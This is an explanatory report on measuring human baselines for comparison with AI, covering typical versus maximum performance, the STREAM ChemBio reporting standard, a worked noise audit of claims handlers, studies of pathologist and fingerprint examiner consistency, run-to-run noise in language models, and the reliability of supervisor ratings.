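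A correlation doesn't measure how far everyone's performance falls on an ordinary day, and there is less evidence on that. Klehe and Latham (2008), in *Predicting Typical and Maximum Performance with Measures of Motivation and Abilities*, cite two laboratory experiments in which people did better under maximum conditions and one in which they did not. They knew of no field study that had compared the averages. They also quote Sackett's 2007 judgment that little research had directly measured how closely typical and maximum performance are related. Many field studies had measured the two in different situations or at different times, so other differences could explain the results.

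Evaluators therefore need to measure the gap in each job rather than look it up. It is probably larger for dull work that nobody checks than for work done in sight of a patient or passenger.

### What the STREAM standard requires

AI developers also have to decide how hard to push the people they test. The reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* requires a developer that uses a human baseline to report, at a minimum, how long people had and what resources they could use, such as the internet or specialist software. For full credit, the developer must also describe how it motivated them, how long they spent on a typical question, and any signs that they were not trying. It must include all this in its own report even if another organisation ran the test.

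The standard's example of a good description uses an invented test. Fifteen experts have eight hours, a limit based on a pilot with three other experts. They may use the internet but not AI. They earn $200 an hour, with bonuses that rise to $200 for a score above 80%. Fourteen of the 15 rate their own effort at 8 out of 10 or higher.

A developer must also explain how it got the best performance out of its model, including the prompts, tools and limits on computing. A model can score much higher with better prompts and tools, and people can score much higher with more time, the right software and a reason to try. If a developer works hard to bring out the model's abilities but pays experts a small flat fee, the model will seem more dangerous than it is.

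Developers who leave out a human baseline must explain why and give readers something else to compare the model's score with. Acceptable reasons include cost, legal restrictions and evidence that older models already far outperform experts.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the whole standard, of which human baselines are only one part. Each report included several recommended details, but the developers reported many inconsistently, and a few were missing from all three.

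### Which kind of performance to measure

Testers should measure best performance when they want to know whether a model could help someone do serious harm. A person trying to misuse it can keep changing the prompt until something works, so testers need to know the most the model can do. They compare it with motivated experts to find out whether it offers an ability that otherwise takes years of training. *STREAM (ChemBio)* adds that testers should try to match the time and resources a likely attacker would have.

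When an AI would take over routine work such as handling claims, the human baseline should be typical performance, because customers get the decisions that handlers make on an ordinary busy day. The AI should also run as it would after deployment, with no extra attempts or specially written prompts. A weak human baseline makes a model look too dangerous in a test of biological knowledge, but it makes a claims AI look better than it is, which could lead a company to deploy it when it shouldn't.

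The claims office can measure how its handlers perform both at their best and in everyday work. It already knows that senior staff disagree with 8% of the handlers' everyday decisions. Suppose it gives a random group of handlers a test with a similar mix of claims, and the same reviewers disagree with 5%. The AI's 7% is then worse than the handlers at their best but better than their normal work.

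If nothing else will change, the office should compare the AI with the 8%. But the three-point gap is three times the AI's lead, so the managers should ask what caused it. If the handlers did better because the test gave them a quiet room and no ringing phones, the office may be able to provide those without buying anything from the seller. Closing just over a third of the gap would put the staff ahead of the AI.

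## Measuring how much judgments vary between people and within one person

An error rate measures how often decisions are wrong, but most of the claims the office pays also need a valuation. Two handlers can both be right to pay a claim and still settle it for very different sums. The managers therefore need to know how far payouts are from the correct figure, and how much that depends on which handler opens the file and on what day they open it.

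### Bias, noise and total error

The best-known account of how judgments vary between and within people is *Noise: A Flaw in Human Judgment* (2021), by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. *Noise* treats a judgment as a measurement in which the human mind is the instrument, and divides its error into bias and noise.

Suppose five handlers value the same damaged kitchen at £6,000, £5,600, £5,400, £5,200 and £4,800, and the correct figure is £5,000. Their average valuation is £5,400, which is £400 too high. This £400 error is their bias. The valuations have a standard deviation of £400 around their average, which is their noise.

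To get one figure for total error, the office squares each handler's error and takes the average, the mean squared error. For the kitchen it is 320,000, which equals 400² + 400². In general,

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

This works because each error is the average error plus a deviation from it, and the deviations add up to zero. Taking the square root converts the result back into pounds, which gives £566 here. By this measure, £400 of noise adds as much error as £400 of bias.

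The noise in an organisation as a whole, which the book calls system noise, has three parts. Level noise is variation in people's averages: one handler pays more than her colleagues on claims of every kind, much as some supervisors rate every employee highly. Stable pattern noise comes from lasting differences in how people respond to particular cases. A handler of average generosity may always pay more than others for jewellery and less for carpets. Occasion noise, as in the handler who judged the same file differently on Monday and on Friday, comes from passing causes such as tiredness or hurry. The parts combine in the same way:

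system noise² = level noise² + stable pattern noise² + occasion noise²

Other writers divide noise differently. Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes (2024), in *Precision in the Face of Noise*, apply the account to radiotherapy and count occasion noise as part of pattern noise, so their equation has only two parts. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, calls all stable tendencies in a person's judgments "bias" and uses "noise" only for occasion noise. A report of "low noise" can therefore mean that people agree with one another, or only that each person judges consistently from one occasion to the next.

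### Running a noise audit

A noise audit gives the same cases to many people, who judge them separately, and measures how far their answers differ. It needs no reference standard, because two handlers should value the same claim alike whatever the right value is. The Uncertainty Project's *Noise Audit* summarises the book's procedure, which would run like this in the claims office:

1. The office forms a team with a project manager, people who know claims work well, and a senior sponsor who answers for the quality of payouts.
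2. The experts write cases that resemble real claims closely enough for the handlers to take them seriously.
3. They also write a questionnaire for handlers to fill in after the last case, asking which facts mattered most to them.
4. The team shows the cases to the managers, asks how much disagreement they expect, and gets them to agree in advance to accept the result.
5. The handlers value every case on their own, all during the same half day. The team calls the exercise a study of decision-making, not a noise audit, and keeps individual answers anonymous.
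6. The team calculates the noise, splits it into its parts, and uses the questionnaires to look for causes.
7. The sponsor and managers receive the results with proposals for better training, rules or information.

The fourth step stops managers from saying later that they knew all along, or that the cases were unrealistic. But because the audit is announced, handlers may perform at their best, and it may find less noise than there is on an ordinary day.

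Kahneman ran an early audit of 48 underwriters at a large insurance company in 2015, according to Insurance Thought Leadership's *Our Big Problem*. The underwriters, who decide what to charge for a policy, priced policies for the same invented customers. Kahneman recalled in Contagious' *Expert Perspectives* that he asked the company's executives how much they expected two underwriters picked at random to differ. They expected about 10%.

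The percentage is the difference between the two prices divided by their average, a calculation Kahneman explains in Conversable Economist's *Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (2019). If one underwriter charges $8,000 and another $12,000, they differ by 40%. The median difference between underwriters in the audit was 55%, according to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company?* (2021). The company's claims adjusters, who do much the same work as the office's handlers, differed by 43%. The executives' low estimate was typical, since 828 senior executives in various industries also gave a median answer of 10% when surveyed for the book about how much expert judgments vary. One executive at the insurer estimated that noise in underwriting cost the company hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

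In McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, Sibony describes an investment firm that was similarly surprised by how much its analysts disagreed. They valued one company from the same accounts, supposedly using the same methods, and any two valuations differed by 44% on average.

These percentages combine all three kinds of noise. If each person judges each case only once, nobody can tell whether two people differ because of lasting habits or because one of them judged differently than usual that day. To separate the two, each person has to judge the same cases again.

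### The office's audit of payouts

Ten of the office's handlers value the same twenty claims, then value them again some weeks later in a different order. This gives 400 valuations, and the office uses a different comparison to measure each kind of noise.

The office measures occasion noise by comparing each handler with herself. For each of the 200 pairs, it subtracts the first valuation from the second. The standard deviation of these differences is £1,131. Each difference contains the occasion noise of two valuations, so its variance (the square of the standard deviation) is twice the variance of the occasion noise in one valuation. Dividing £1,131 by √2 gives occasion noise of £800. The standard deviation is also unaffected by any general shift, such as all the handlers becoming a little more generous the second time.

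The handlers' averages across the twenty claims have a standard deviation of £645. Part of this comes from the other two kinds of noise, which do not average out completely over twenty claims. Removing that part leaves £600 of level noise. This is the least certain of the three figures because there were only ten handlers.

To estimate stable pattern noise, the office averages each handler's two valuations of a claim, then adjusts for how generous the handler is and how expensive the claim is. The remainder has a standard deviation of £1,063. Averaging two valuations only halves the occasion variance, so the office removes the half that is left, which brings the standard deviation down to £900.

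System noise is therefore √(600² + 900² + 800²), or about £1,345. If errors follow a bell curve, the median difference between two handlers is 0.95 times the system noise, or about £1,280. That is 43% of a £3,000 claim, the same percentage as for the insurance company's claims adjusters. If the handlers had differed by only 10%, as the executives expected, system noise would have been about £315.

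To find the bias, the office needs correct values, so it investigates all twenty claims fully. It finds that the handlers overpay by £400 on average. The AI values the same claims several times, and the office measures the AI's errors against the same correct values.

| | Handlers | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | £400 | £700 |
| Level noise | £600 | none |
| Pattern noise or pattern error | £900 | £900 |
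| Occasion noise or run-to-run noise | £800 | £200 |
| Root mean squared error | £1,404 | £1,158 |

The AI has no level noise because there is only one of it, and any general tendency to overpay is already counted in its bias. Its pattern error is how much it consistently misjudges particular claims.

The AI errs less overall, although its bias is £300 larger. The managers might still prefer their staff if they care mostly about the total the company pays out, because noise largely cancels across thousands of claims while bias adds up. On every 1,000 claims like these, the handlers would overpay by about £400,000 in total and the AI by £700,000. The cancelling doesn't help an individual customer, since a payout that is £1,000 too low hurts her even if somebody else receives £1,000 too much.

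Bias is also easier to correct. If the office took £700 off each of the AI's valuations, the AI's root mean squared error would fall to £922. The same correction would reduce the handlers' error only to £1,345, assuming they didn't notice the deduction and raise their valuations. But twenty claims are too few to set the deduction, because with a pattern error of £900, the AI's average error on a different twenty claims could easily be £400 higher or lower.

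Averaging helps people more than it helps the AI.

| Who values the claim | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|
| One handler | £1,404 |
| One handler twice, weeks apart, taking the average | £1,285 |
| The AI, once | £1,158 |
| The AI, averaging five runs | £1,144 |
| Two handlers, taking the average | £1,032 |

Averaging the valuations of two handlers working separately would beat the AI, because it halves all three parts of their squared noise. Running the AI five times barely helps, since run-to-run noise accounts for only 3% of its squared error. The managers could also cost the option of using two handlers, though it doubles the number of valuations.

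How much a second handler helps depends on how much her habits differ from the first's. By Arbuzov's formula, if *k* people's lasting tendencies have a correlation of *ρ* with one another, averaging their answers reduces those tendencies only as much as averaging *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*) independent people would. Twelve people trained so alike that the correlation is 0.9 reduce them only as much as 1.1 independent people would. Their occasion noise still averages out, so the panel's answers are steadier than one member's but almost as biased.

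### What the calculation assumes

The human total of £1,404 leaves out mistakes that the handlers share but that cancel out on average. For example, the handlers might all overvalue water damage and undervalue theft. These mistakes would not show up in their average bias or as disagreement between them. The AI's pattern error includes such mistakes because the office measured it against the correct values, while the handlers' pattern noise measures only how they differ from one another. The comparison is fair only if the handlers share no mistakes about particular claims.

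The office can check this assumption by calculating the root mean squared error directly from all 400 valuations. If the result is close to £1,404, the assumption holds. If the handlers also shared claim-specific errors of £500, the result would be about £1,490, and the AI's lead would be larger than the table shows.

The calculation also assumes that the handlers' second valuations are independent of their first. A handler who remembers that she paid £2,400 will tend to write £2,400 again, which makes her look more consistent than she is. It helps to wait several weeks, change the order of the claims, and choose ordinary ones, because people remember unusual claims such as a stolen harp.

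As with the error rates earlier, independent mistakes in the correct values add equally to the squared totals for the handlers and the AI, so both totals change but the gap between them stays the same. *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning* examined two tests of common sense that rely on people's answers and found enough noise in those answers to change the measured scores of both people and ChatGPT, often by statistically significant margins.

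Finally, squaring makes one error of £2,000 count as much as four errors of £1,000. That suits an insurer that worries most about large mistakes. If the office cares equally about every pound, it should also compare the average size of the errors, ignoring their direction.

### How far professionals differ from one another

In the United States, 123 radiologists interpreted 35,895 diagnostic mammograms between 1996 and 2003. Doctors order these mammograms when a woman already has a possible breast problem. The median radiologist found 79% of the cancers, but individual rates ranged from 27% to 100%. The median false-alarm rate was 4.3%, with a range from 0% to 16%.

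Part of that spread is due to chance. Each radiologist read about 290 examinations on average, most of them from women without cancer, so missing one or two cancers could change a radiologist's score substantially. The patients also differed, but some differences between radiologists remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' characteristics. Radiologists at academic medical centres found 88% of cancers and had a false-alarm rate of 7.8%, compared with 76% and 4.2% for other radiologists. Those who spent at least a fifth of their time on breast imaging found 80% of cancers, compared with 70% for the rest.

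Giving everyone the same cases removes the differences between patients. In *Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms*, 28 radiologists read the same 200 mammograms, about 30 of them from women with cancer. Individual radiologists found between 63% and 97% of the cancers and correctly cleared between 34% and 85% of the healthy women.

Chance can explain much of the range on cancers but very little of the range on healthy women. If all 28 radiologists had been equally good, with an average of 84%, random error on 30 cancers could still have spread them from about 70% to 97%. On 170 healthy women, with an average of 64%, it would have spread them only from about 57% to 71%. The radiologists clearly differed in how readily they called a healthy woman back for more tests. If a hospital compared an AI with just one of them, whether the AI looked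 better or worse on false alarms could depend on which radiologist it picked.

### When the same person sees the same case twice

Forty-nine pathologists from eight US states each diagnosed 60 breast biopsies, then diagnosed the same 60 again at least nine months later. The researchers compared how often pathologists agreed with themselves and how often they agreed with one another.

| Diagnosis | Agreement with own earlier diagnosis | Agreement with another pathologist |
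|---|---|---|
| Invasive cancer | 92% | 89% |
| Ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS) | 84% | 79% |
| Atypia (abnormal cells that are not cancer) | 53% | 43% |
| Benign, without atypia | 84% | 77% |

For atypia, a pathologist's second diagnosis was little more likely than a colleague's to match the first. Across the four diagnoses, pathologists disagreed with their own earlier judgments 70% to 82% as often as they disagreed with one another.

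Fingerprint examiners show a similar pattern. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) retested 72 examiners about seven months after an initial test. Each examiner compared 25 pairs of prints again, without being told that they had seen them before. Each pair had one print like those found at crime scenes and one from a known person, and the researchers knew which pairs matched.

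The examiners repeated 89% of their identifications and about 90% of their exclusions (decisions that the prints came from different people). Most of the decisions they changed became "inconclusive". On pairs that did not match, examiners disagreed with their own earlier decisions about 70% as often as they disagreed with one another. They repeated 92% of the identifications they had rated easy or moderate, but 69% of those they had rated difficult.

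The examiners were less likely to repeat their mistakes than their correct answers. When they looked again at 226 matching pairs they had wrongly excluded, they excluded only 68 (30%) a second time. They repeated none of the four false identifications that were retested. An organisation could therefore catch many mistakes by having the same examiner look again months later. Ulery and colleagues estimate that this would cut wrong exclusions from 8.8% of matching pairs to 2.7%, and that a check by a different examiner who had not seen the first answer would cut them to 1.7%.

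Most of this inconsistency also appears quickly. Some examiners happened to see the same crime-scene print twice during the initial test, usually within about a week. They agreed with themselves 92.2% of the time on whether it was good enough to identify someone, compared with 89.7% after seven months. So changes in training or experience over the seven months can explain only a small part of the inconsistency.

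These results are hard to reconcile with the book's tentative suggestion that occasion noise is often only a small share of the total. When an answer depends on which side of a line a case falls, the rate of disagreement rises roughly in proportion to the size of the noise. If people disagree with themselves 70% to 82% as often as with others, occasion noise makes up about half to two thirds of squared system noise. This calculation is rough, and both groups were working with many borderline cases, but it is still a good reason for the claims office to measure occasion noise instead of assuming that it is small. In the office's own audit, the share was 35%.

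### What changed answers reveal about error

If a case has one right answer and a person gives two different answers, at least one of them is wrong. This puts a floor under the human error rate, and nobody needs to know the right answers to calculate it. Suppose people judge *n* cases twice and change their answer on *c* of them. They have given 2*n* answers, and at least *c* are wrong, so the error rate is at least

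*c* / 2*n*

or half the share of cases on which they changed their minds.

*Training on PD-L1 scoring in non-small cell lung cancer* (Bänfer, Diezko and colleagues, 2026) reports on courses that taught 751 pathologists from 63 countries to estimate the share of tumour cells carrying PD-L1, as the three pathologists did in the study of 199 lung cancer samples. Only the 301 on the two-day course scored any cases twice. Each scored the same 15 cases on both days, with new labels on the second day so that nobody could recognise a case by its number.

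Pathologists scored the same tumours on two different days, giving 4,441 pairs of scores. In 380 pairs (8.6%), the two scores fell on different sides of the 50% cutoff. At least one score in each of those pairs was on the wrong side, so the error rate was at least 4.3% (380 of 8,882 scores). At the 1% cutoff, pathologists changed their answer on 4.1% of pairs, so the error rate was at least 2%.

The true error rate is probably well above the floor, because the floor doesn't count mistakes a person makes both times. Across all the courses, 12.7% of scores were on the opposite side of the 50% cutoff from the score three experts agreed on, about three times the floor. Some of that difference may come from the experts' own errors. They scored one tumour at 60%, but the pathologists' average was 44.6%, and nearly half the pathologists put it below the cutoff.

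Both figures are probably higher than they would be in everyday pathology, because the organisers chose many cases close to the cutoffs, where a small change in the estimate changes the answer. On the other hand, trainees did the second scoring only a day after the first and needed at least 85% agreement with themselves to pass. They had the opportunity and a motive to remember their answers, which may have lowered the figure for variation within one person.

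The claims office can also use the floor to check its earlier correction for senior staff's mistakes. When the office allowed for senior staff being wrong on 6% of claims, the handlers' estimated error rate fell to 2.3%. Suppose the handlers decide the same 1,000 claims again and reverse 6% of their own decisions. At least 3% of their answers must then be wrong, so 2.3% looks too low. The office should doubt either the 6% error rate for senior staff or the assumption that the two groups make mistakes independently.

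The floor cannot show that an AI is better than people. An AI that gives the same answer every time has a floor of zero, even if it is wrong on one claim in five.

### Objections to treating variation as error

Some differences between people are legitimate, so Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein define noise as *unwanted* variation. In the McKinsey interview, Sibony gives the example of two doctors who diagnose the same patient differently, so at least one must be wrong. *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making*, a review of research in medicine, separates judgments that aim at a true value from evaluative judgments, which have no true value. The floor on error applies only to judgments that aim at a true value.

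A fingerprint examiner who moves from "identification" to "inconclusive" on a smudged print has changed her mind about whether the evidence is good enough, and both answers may be defensible. The same is probably true of academic judgments. Arbuzov cites experiments in which NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, sent the same papers to two committees in 2014 and again in 2021. Each time, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Some reviewers must have made mistakes, but others may have valued originality more than rigour.

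In the claims office, the objection applies to goodwill payments and the tone of a letter. It has little force when the policy promises the cost of replacing a kitchen. Even when two different payouts are defensible, customers with identical losses can reasonably complain if the amount depends on who handled the claim. The managers should decide before the audit which differences they will accept, and leave those differences out of the calculation.

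The size of the noise also depends on the cases. Ulery and colleagues deliberately used difficult prints and warn that their rates don't represent all situations. Bänfer and colleagues cite an earlier study in which ten pathologists scored 60 tumours for PD-L1 twice. At the 50% cutoff they changed 8.7% of their answers, almost the same as the trainees, but at the 1% cutoff they changed 10.3%, two and a half times the trainees' rate. Different tumours or better training could explain the gap. The office therefore shouldn't quote its £1,345 as a fixed property of its handlers, because the figure depends on the twenty claims used. To get a figure for ordinary work, it should draw those claims at random from that work.

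Some well-known findings about the causes of noise are also in dispute. In 2011, Shai Danziger and colleagues reported that Israeli parole boards granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session and almost none just before a meal break. Critics replied that the order of cases was not random, since prisoners without lawyers, who win parole less often, tended to come last before a break. If they are right, much of the pattern comes from differences between the cases rather than the judges' hunger. This weakens one explanation of occasion noise, but not the evidence that people are inconsistent, because the pathologists and examiners who changed their answers saw identical cases.

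### Testing the AI by the same rules

A fixed formula eliminates noise because it gives the same judgment until someone changes it, as Sibony says of algorithms in general. But the language models that many offices now consider can give a different answer each time they read the same file. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this variation prediction noise and separates it from data noise, which comes from testing on one set of questions instead of another.

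Prediction noise is easier to measure than a handler's occasion noise, because an office can run an AI afresh as often as it likes, while people, as Wang points out, cannot completely forget their earlier answers. In the office's audit, the differences between pairs of runs would have a standard deviation of about £283, and dividing by √2 gives the £200 in the table.

Repeating the runs also makes comparisons more precise. Wang gives the example of HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems. If two models each solve about half of the problems, the gap between them must be 11 percentage points to be statistically significant, if the tester ignores that both faced the same problems. Comparing the models problem by problem and averaging over many runs reduces the required gap to between 2 and 4 points. The office can use averages to estimate the AI's bias more exactly. But if the AI will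 value each customer's claim only once, the total must still include its run-to-run noise.

Testers can suppress prediction noise by fixing the random seed, the number that determines the AI's random choices. Wang calls this brittle because it works only as long as the model stays exactly the same. Even with a fixed seed, the AI may change its answer when the same facts are worded differently. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) tested AI models that choose between two options or neither. The researchers changed only the surface of the text, for instance by adding social-media filler words. For the most robust model, a version of GPT, each type of change altered about 2% of decisions. For a version of Llama, one type altered 12%, although the researchers had set the model to give the same answer whenever the text was the same. If each case had one right answer, at least 6% of Llama's decisions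 were wrong, by the same reasoning that gives a minimum error rate for people.

Customers write differently, so the claims office should prepare several versions of each of its twenty claims that differ only in spelling, tone and the order of the facts. The AI should value every version, and the handlers should value a reworded version in an extra round, because a badly spelled letter may sway them too. If rewording added £300 of noise to the AI's valuations, its root mean squared error would rise from £1,158 to about £1,196, still below the handlers' £1,404. The AI would become less accurate than the handlers only if rewording added about £790 more noise to its valuations than to theirs.

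The office will have to repeat these runs whenever the seller updates the model. A new version may value some kinds of claim quite differently from the tested one, even if it is more accurate on average.

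## What supervisor ratings can and cannot say about human performance

The claims office already collects yearly appraisal scores for every handler, so using them as a measure costs nothing extra. *Relative Importance of Performance Factors* explains that organisations appraise staff to give them feedback and to make decisions about pay, promotion and dismissal that they could defend in court. The scores are an attractive human baseline because they cover all staff and reflect months of ordinary work, whereas people may perform at their best on a test. Supervisors also notice things that can't be marked right or wrong when claims are re-checked, such as how well a handler calms an angry customer.

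But nobody can turn a rating into an error rate. A supervisor who gives a handler 4 out of 5 means, roughly, that she is better than most handlers he has known. If everyone in the office began making twice as many mistakes, he would probably give much the same scores, because the handlers' relative performance would be the same. An office with an average score of 3.9 could be getting 2% of claims wrong or 15%, so the managers can't compare that score with the AI's 7% error rate.

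Asking supervisors to appraise the AI wouldn't solve this. They would know they were rating a machine, and they would have known it for only a few weeks. Hannah Rothstein's 1990 study of ratings of 9,975 employees at 79 organisations found that two raters agreed more the longer they had known the employee, and that additional time made the most difference in the first 12 months.

### How well two supervisors agree

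Ratings could still be useful for ranking the handlers if different supervisors ranked them alike. Researchers measure such agreement by having two supervisors rate the same employees and correlating their scores. The correlation is the interrater reliability of one supervisor's rating. Four meta-analyses have pooled these studies and reached different results.

In *Comparative analysis of the reliability of job performance ratings* (1996), Viswesvaran, Ones and Schmidt pooled 40 studies of 14,650 employees and estimated the reliability of one supervisor's overall rating at 0.52. When the same supervisor rated the same people twice, reliability was about 0.81. Two supervisors therefore disagree more because of lasting differences of opinion than because either one's judgment varies from day to day.

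Conway and Huffcutt (1997), in *Psychometric Properties of Multisource Performance Ratings*, estimated the reliability of one supervisor's rating at 0.50, one colleague's at 0.37 and one subordinate's at 0.30. Employees' self-ratings correlated only 0.22 with their supervisors' ratings, so the office would learn little by asking handlers how good they are.

A 2019 meta-analysis of 224 samples found that supervisors' ratings had a reliability of 0.61 when given for research projects and 0.45 when given for administrative purposes such as pay and promotion.

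In *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (2024), Zhou and colleagues pooled 132 samples and estimated interrater reliability at 0.65 overall, 0.57 for managers and 0.68 for everyone else. Because reliability varies so much by type of job, they recommend using a figure for the particular job or organisation instead of one overall average.

### Why the estimates differ

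Part of the gap between 0.52 and 0.65 probably comes from how the researchers weighted the studies. Rothstein's employees made up more than two thirds of the people in the 1996 analysis, so her result, also about 0.52, largely determined the average. Zhou and colleagues used a method that stops a few very large studies from dominating the average. Suppose one study of 10,000 people finds a reliability of 0.52, and nine studies of 500 people find 0.65. Weighting by size gives an average of 0.56, while weighting the studies equally gives 0.64.

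Ratings also depend on what they will be used for. A supervisor who rates people for a researcher has little reason to distort the scores. When a pay rise depends on the scores, one supervisor may want to reward loyalty and another to avoid a quarrel, so their scores differ more.

Reliability also depends on how much the employees differ. Suppose real differences between handlers account for 65% of the variance in ratings, and disagreement between supervisors accounts for the other 35%. The office then dismisses its weakest handlers and promotes its best, which halves the variance from real differences. Reliability falls from 0.65 to 0.325 / (0.325 + 0.35) = 0.48, although the supervisors judge as well as before. Low reliability may therefore mean only that the handlers perform similarly.

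None of the published reliability figures fits the claims office well. Its handlers are not managers, which suggests a figure near 0.68, but the supervisors rated them for pay and promotion, which suggests 0.45. The office can get its own figure by asking a second supervisor who knows the handlers to rate them separately. With 30 handlers that figure would be rough, since a true reliability of 0.65 could easily produce an estimate of 0.4 or 0.8.

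### What the reliability means for one handler

Reliability becomes easier to interpret as a margin of error. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of one rating is

standard error = √(1 − reliability)

The standard error of measurement is the typical gap between a handler's score and the average she would get from a great many supervisors. It is 0.59 standard deviations at a reliability of 0.65 and 0.74 at a reliability of 0.45. If the office's scores have a standard deviation of 0.6 points on the five-point scale, a handler who scored 4.0 could plausibly have an average anywhere from 3.3 to 4.7 at a reliability of 0.65. At 0.45 the range is 3.1 to 4.9, which covers most of the scores supervisors give.

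A second supervisor helps. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of *k* supervisors' ratings, where *r* is the reliability of one:

*r*ₖ = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

For two supervisors at 0.65, this is 1.30 / 1.65 = 0.79.

| Reliability of one rating | Standard error (standard deviations) | Chance that the better of two handlers has the higher rating | Reliability of two supervisors' average |
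|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.59 | 80% | 0.79 |
| 0.57 | 0.66 | 77% | 0.73 |
| 0.52 | 0.69 | 76% | 0.68 |
| 0.45 | 0.74 | 73% | 0.62 |

The third column assumes that scores follow a bell curve and that "better" means judged better by supervisors in general. A coin toss would put the better handler ahead 50% of the time.

If the office's reliability is 0.45, it needs ratings from five supervisors to match the accuracy of two at 0.65, and few handlers have five supervisors who know their work. The formula also assumes that supervisors form their opinions separately. Supervisors who discuss the handlers with each other will agree more often without knowing any more about them.

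Ratings are more dependable for groups, because some of the error averages out. If six of 30 handlers drop out of a controlled test, managers can compare their average rating with that of the 24 who finished. A clearly lower average among the six would be a sign that the test had lost its weaker handlers, unless one generous or strict supervisor had rated most of them.

### The supervisor's part in the score

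Scullen, Mount and Goff (2000), in *Understanding the latent structure of job performance ratings*, tried to separate how much of a rating reflects the employee from how much reflects the rater. They used two sets of data, one on 2,350 managers and the other on 2,142. Each manager received ratings from two bosses, two peers and two subordinates, and also rated himself or herself. The raters' personal tendencies accounted for 62% of the variation in ratings in one set and 53% in the other. The managers' performance accounted for 21% and 25%.

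Those shares come from ratings of managers by all kinds of colleagues, so supervisors rating claims handlers would probably do better. But *Uncertainty about Rater Variance and Small Dimension Effects Impact Reliability*, by Jackson, Michaelides and colleagues, used only supervisors' ratings of managers, from two British samples, and still traced about half the variation or more to the raters.

They also found that scores for separate qualities, such as teamwork or communication, accounted for only 1% to 11% of the variation, because supervisors mostly gave a person similar marks for everything. The psychologist Edward Thorndike made the same complaint in 1920. If a claims manager used the "accuracy" score from the appraisal form as the human baseline, it would mostly reflect the supervisor's general opinion of the handler.

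Supervisor ratings can also be too lenient. Supervisors have to work with the people they rate, and researchers have repeatedly found that they give higher scores when the ratings count for pay or promotion. If 95% of the office's handlers "meet expectations", the managers may conclude that 95% of them are good enough and that the AI must be nearly perfect to replace them, which sets the baseline too high. High reliability would not reveal the problem, because a correlation doesn't change when all of one supervisor's scores shift up or down by the same amount. If one supervisor gives three handlers 3, 4 and 5 and another gives them 1, 2 and 3, the correlation between their scores is still 1.

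Ratings also correlate fairly weakly with what people produce. In 1995, William Bommer and colleagues pooled studies that compared ratings with objective records such as sales or output, and found a correlation of about 0.39, even after correcting for unreliable measurement. At that level, the higher-rated of two employees would have the better record about 63% of the time. Flaws in the records may explain part of this, because a salesperson with a rich territory will sell more, and a complaints log misses most errors. Supervisors may also give credit for work that the records don't capture, such as training a new colleague. The low correlation is a good reason not to substitute ratings for error counts, though it doesn't prove that supervisors are wrong about their staff.

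### Correcting a correlation for unreliable ratings

Sellers sometimes use ratings to show that an AI judges work as people do. Suppose the seller offers the claims office a second product, an AI that reads handlers' files and scores the quality of their work, so that supervisors don't have to. The AI scores 30 handlers, and its scores correlate at 0.40 with the supervisors' ratings.

The seller points out that the ratings are themselves unreliable, which lowers any correlation with them. This is true, and the standard remedy is the correction for attenuation:

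corrected correlation = observed correlation / √reliability

The result estimates how closely the AI would agree with a perfectly reliable rating, such as the average of very many supervisors' ratings. It depends heavily on the reliability figure the seller uses in the formula.

| Reliability assumed | AI's corrected correlation | One supervisor's corrected correlation | AI's as a share of the supervisor's |
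|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 62% |
| 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.72 | 77% |
| 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 89% |

The seller can raise the AI's result from 0.50 to 0.60 by citing a different meta-analysis. The third column corrects a supervisor's rating in the same way and shows a larger effect. If supervisors are unreliable, the ratings used to test the AI are noisier, and the supervisors it is compared with are also less accurate. The same observed 0.40 could mean that the AI is far behind a supervisor or has almost caught up. The managers should therefore ask how well a second supervisor does on the same 30 handlers before they accept any corrected figure.

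The correction does not reduce sampling error. With 30 handlers, an observed correlation of 0.40 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.66, and the correction widens that range as it raises the estimate. The correction can also produce a correlation above 1, which is impossible. For example, an observed 0.70 with an assumed reliability of 0.45 becomes 1.04.

A high corrected figure still wouldn't show that the AI judges work correctly. If supervisors favour handlers who write long notes, an AI that does the same will agree with them closely.

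### Whether disagreement between supervisors is error

The correction treats every disagreement between two supervisors as error. Murphy and DeShon reject this in *Interrater correlations do not estimate the reliability of job performance ratings* (2000). One supervisor may listen to a handler's phone calls while another reads her files. If she is good on the phone and careless on paper, their ratings should differ, and both may be right. Murphy and DeShon argue that such differences are systematic, not random measurement error, and that the correlation between raters can make ratings look either more or less reliable than they are. They recommend generalizability theory, a statistical method that estimates several sources of variation at once and lets the researcher decide which count as error.

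Schmidt, Viswesvaran and Ones (2000), in *Reliability is not validity and validity is not reliability*, replied that Murphy and DeShon had confused reliability, which is whether ratings are consistent, with validity, which is whether they measure the right thing. They also warned that the argument, if taken seriously, would rule out every measurement model in psychology and make meaningful research impossible. In their rejoinder, *Progress in psychometrics* (2000), Murphy and DeShon answered that psychologists had moved beyond such a sharp separation over the previous three decades.

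Later evidence partly supports each side. *The moderating influence of job performance dimensions on convergence*, a meta-analysis of ratings by supervisors and peers, found that two people at the same level disagree as much as two people at different levels. This is a problem for the view that raters disagree because they see the employee from different positions. It also found that, after correction for unreliability, supervisors and peers are rating the same thing when they rate overall performance. Conway and Huffcutt's figures support this less strongly. The correlation between supervisors and peers was 0.34, and correcting for the unreliability of both gives 0.34 / √(0.50 × 0.37) = 0.79, which leaves some room for real differences in perspective. *Rater source factors represent important subcomponents of the criterion construct space* goes further and calls the views of different groups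 "alternative, perhaps equally valid perspectives".

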